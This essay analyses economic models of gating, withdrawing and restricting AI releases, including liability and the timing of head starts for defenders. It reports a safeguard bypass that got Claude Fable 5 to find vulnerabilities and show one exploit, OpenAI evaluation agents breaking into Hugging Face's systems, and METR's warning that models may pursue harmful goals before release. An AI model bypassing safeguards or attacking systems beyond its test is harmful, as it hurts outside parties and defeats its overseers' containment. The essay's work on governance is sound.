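A gatekeeper with a loss ratio of 100 needs odds of 1 to 100 before releasing a system. If all harm is equally visible, a system that has passed one evaluation reaches those odds after five months of use without an incident, but the developer has to release the system to observe those months.

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) analyses this problem with an economic model. A planner doesn't know whether a product is good or bad for society. Before release, the planner can pay to test it, and noisy evidence gradually raises or lowers the estimated chance that it is bad. After release, a good product brings a steady benefit and a bad one does steady harm. Evidence keeps arriving without further payment, so the only drawback of learning this way is the harm a bad product does. The planner can withdraw the product at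 any time.

The best policy has three thresholds. For illustration, suppose the planner releases a product when the chance that it is bad falls to 5%, withdraws a released product when the chance rises to 20%, and abandons an unreleased one when it rises to 30%. A product with a 10% chance of being bad would then stay in use if it was already released, but would need more testing if it wasn't. The standard is higher for an unreleased product because the planner can still test it without exposing anyone to harm. For the same reason, the planner would keep testing an unreleased product at 25% but withdraw a released one.

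Let L be the monthly harm from a bad product divided by the monthly benefit from a good one. A planner who thought only about the current month would withdraw the product when the odds that it is bad exceeded 1/L, as in the loss-ratio rule. Solving the model gives a higher threshold:

withdraw when the odds exceed (1/L) × a/(a − 1), where a = ½ × (1 + √(1 + 4r/m))

Here r is the monthly rate at which the planner discounts the future, and m is how far a month of use moves the natural log of the odds towards the truth, on average. Suppose L is 10. If use provides almost no evidence, the threshold is close to 1 to 10. If m is half of r, the threshold is 1 to 5, and if m is 3.2 times r, it is 1 to 2. So the planner may keep a product that does more harm than good on average, because it could still turn out to be good and the planner can withdraw it if it doesn't.

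In this model, withdrawal is final. A developer that can instead suspend an AI system, test it and bring it back has less reason to keep it running when its safety is in doubt.

### When easy withdrawal justifies a more lenient gate

Suppose each system in the running example has a useful life of 12 months and its harm or benefit is spread evenly over that time. All harm is equally visible, and the developer withdraws flagged systems at the end of each month. An unsafe system then stays in use for 3.3 months on average and does 27% of the harm it would otherwise have done. A safe one stays for 11.4 months on average and delivers 95% of its benefit. Without monitoring, a gatekeeper should release a system that has passed one evaluation only if the loss ratio is below 18. Monitoring raises that cutoff to about 62.

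The option to withdraw a system later can justify a more lenient gate only if withdrawal stops the harm. If unsafe systems do all their harm in the first month, withdrawal comes too late to prevent any of it, but false alarms still remove safe systems. The cutoff is then about 17, slightly lower than without monitoring. Withdrawal also prevents little harm once a system's weights are published, since anyone can keep a copy and go on using it. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore can't justify a lenient gate by promising to withdraw the system later.

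Withdrawing a system may also be expensive because people have come to depend on it. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) models a regulator who can either block an activity at the start or allow it, learn its true effect and then pay to undo it. In this model, the regulator should block the activity at the start only if its expected effect is negative and undoing it costs more than a certain amount.

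For example, suppose a system is equally likely to be worth 10 or −20 to society in its first period, and that its remaining life is worth three times as much, good or bad. If the regulator releases it and withdraws it after one period if it turns out badly, the expected value is

−5 + 3 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × cost of withdrawal

This is positive if withdrawal costs less than 20, so the regulator should release the system even though it is harmful on average. If withdrawal costs between 20 and 60, the regulator should block the system, but would still withdraw a harmful one already in use. If withdrawal costs more than 60, the regulator would keep even a system that has proved harmful, because removing it would cost more than the harm still to come.

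Firms can deliberately make a release harder to reverse. Ottaviani and Wickelgren prove that a firm free to choose how hard its activity is to reverse will make it harder to reverse than is best for society. They suggest that Facebook made a later break-up harder by integrating its platform with WhatsApp's after regulators had approved the merger. An AI developer could do the same by retiring the older model that customers would otherwise fall back on. A regulator who expects this has more reason to be strict before release.

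### How liability and the threat of withdrawal affect developers

In Henry and colleagues' model, an unregulated firm releases its product immediately and never withdraws it, because it earns the same whether the product is good or bad. Making the firm pay for harm changes this, but the right amount is hard to set.

Suppose a good product is worth 10 a month to society, of which the firm earns 4. A bad one costs society 20 a month, and the firm still earns 4. If the firm had to pay 24 for each month a bad product was on the market, it would lose 20 a month, the same as society. But it would still get less than half the benefit from a good product, so it would give up on testing too soon, release too late and withdraw too early.

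If the firm pays 12 instead, it loses 8 a month on a bad product. Its gain and its loss are now both 40% of society's, so it withdraws at the right time. It still gives up on testing too soon, because it pays the full cost of the tests but has only 40% of the gains and losses at stake. It also releases too early, because more information is worth less to the firm than to society.

A regulator can order withdrawal at the same point without making the firm pay. The firm then keeps its earnings until the order comes, so it is willing to test longer before giving up. If testing is cheap, it also releases sooner than it would under liability.

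Henry and colleagues conclude that the best mix of regulation and liability depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the firm. If that benefit is small, the regulator should control release and withdrawal and also impose liability, because liability discourages firms from spending too long on products that are probably bad. If the benefit is large, the regulator should drop liability and be more lenient about release and withdrawal, so that firms don't abandon promising products.

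The model gives only limited support for dropping liability for powerful AI, even though such AI could bring large benefits to people who never pay its developer. In the model, harm builds up gradually, withdrawal costs nothing and all evidence is public. With powerful AI, a catastrophe could do most of its harm at once, and often only the developer can see how its system behaves in use.

The prospect of withdrawal can also deter a firm from releasing a system that would be expected to benefit society. Suppose the system in the example from Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model has a 70% chance of being good and withdrawal costs the firm 20. Whether the system is good or bad, the firm earns only 1 in the first period and another 3 afterwards if the system is kept. The firm would expect to lose 2.9, so it doesn't release the system, although release followed by a review would be worth 16 to society.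 The regulator could pay the firm 2.9 to go ahead. Promising never to review the system would also persuade the firm, but release would then be worth only 4 to society. A frontier developer that expects billions in revenue is less likely to be deterred.

According to *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026), a regulator who acts only after release may weaken firms' reasons to look for harm early. In the paper's model, a firm divides limited resources between developing a product and investigating its possible harm, so more investigation makes successful development less likely. Once the product is on the market, the regulator can investigate too. The regulator can fine the firm or ban the product if the harm is known, and may still be able to ban it as a precaution if the harm is not known.

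Figueroa and colleagues find that when rules make the regulator act efficiently, the firm gains nothing from investigating its product's harm. When expected harm is moderate, the regulator allows a product whose harm is unknown, so evidence of harm would only bring a fine. When expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless it has evidence about the harm. Evidence could persuade the regulator to allow it, but the fine would then take all the profit. Capping fines would give the firm a reason to investigate when expected harm is large, but would make the regulator's later decisions less efficient.

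This result applies to products that firms can't easily modify, such as asbestos. AI developers can often retrain a model or add safeguards, so finding a fault early may let them fix it and avoid both the fine and the ban.

### Restricted release

A developer can also release a system only to certain users. Suppose vetted customers would bring 20% of the benefit of a public release but only 1% of the harm. The loss ratio for this limited release is a twentieth of the ratio for public release, so if the public ratio is 100, the limited ratio is 5. The cutoff for a system that has passed one evaluation is 18, which makes the system too risky for the public but acceptable for these customers. The developer will learn little about misuse from them, though, because it chose customers who were unlikely to misuse the system.

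Restricted release can also give defenders a head start. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a new AI system that can find security flaws in software. The developer decides how many weeks defenders will have it before everyone else. Defenders have to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, and full installation takes another nine weeks. Attackers have fewer steps and can also learn about a flaw by studying the patch.

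In the model, giving both sides a better system at the same time hardly helps defenders. When both move from GPT-4o to the much more capable Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defenders' expected loss falls only from 13.8 to 13.2. If defenders have Mythos Preview while attackers still use its predecessor, the loss falls to 9.5 and the attack frequency to 0.26. Withholding the new system from everyone would not give defenders this advantage. In practice, Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox.

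For Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best head start is 24 weeks. But this falls to 12 weeks if their model includes one security flaw instead of two, and it also depends on an assumed cost of delay.

To estimate how often each AI system would succeed at each step, Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts who worked from benchmark results. When the researchers varied these estimates, a head start was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the new system. But they based the variation on how much the five simulated experts disagreed. Because all five were the same model, they probably shared many errors, so the real uncertainty is likely to be larger.

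The advantage also disappears if attackers steal the new system or get an equally good one from another developer. And the approach works only if people can complete the defence during the head start. Software companies can patch a flaw in weeks, but protecting a population against a new pathogen could take much longer.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a safety concern led Anthropic to suspend a widely used model, Claude Fable 5, three days after its release. Anthropic had released it on 9 June alongside Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government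 ordered Anthropic on 12 June to deny both models to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It claimed that every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses. If so, finding one hardly changes the odds that a model is unsafe. A method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities would be much stronger evidence, but testers had not found one.

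Anthropic also reported that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, which would mean that the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have. The company had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and outsiders had little to compare with its account because, according to Anthropic, the government's letter didn't detail its concern.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and responses. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, not to ones nobody has reported yet.

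Access returned in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June the government allowed a list of approved organisations to access Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day.

An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes the order as a secret letter, sent without warning, that in effect withdrew a technology worldwide. S&P Global (2026) reports that other agencies did not review the order, and that the responsible official later told Congress no review was required.

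The government had restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic withdrew access for everyone because it couldn't apply a narrower restriction in time. A developer that wants to restrict a system quickly has to build the means to do so before release. Having a replacement ready also helps. OpenAI could undo its sycophantic GPT-4o update in about a day because it still had the previous version, and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout the suspension.

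### Harm before public release

A gate on public release can't prevent harm that happens earlier. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that thieves could steal a model's weights, employees could secretly misuse the model, and the model could pursue harmful goals during training or internal use. METR thinks testing before public release is probably necessary but not enough.

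Suppose each of the 200 unsafe candidates in the running example has a 5% chance of causing a serious incident before the release decision. The developers should then expect ten such incidents, whatever the pass mark. Eight of them would come from systems that the gate later blocks.

Blocking a system may not end the danger. METR points out that a developer can stop the risks from public or internal use by ending that use, but the risk of theft remains for as long as the developer keeps the weights without strong security.

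Testing can cause harm before a system is released. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model repository. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. A decision about public release would have come too late to prevent the attack. OpenAI needed to decide before the test whether its containment and monitoring were good enough to run it.

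METR recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, monitor that use, and secure a model's weights before developing a more powerful model. It also recommends that they forecast a model's capabilities and not train one that their safeguards can't handle. There is no model to test before training starts, so the decision to train has to rest on forecasts from earlier models and on how well the developer can contain the new one.
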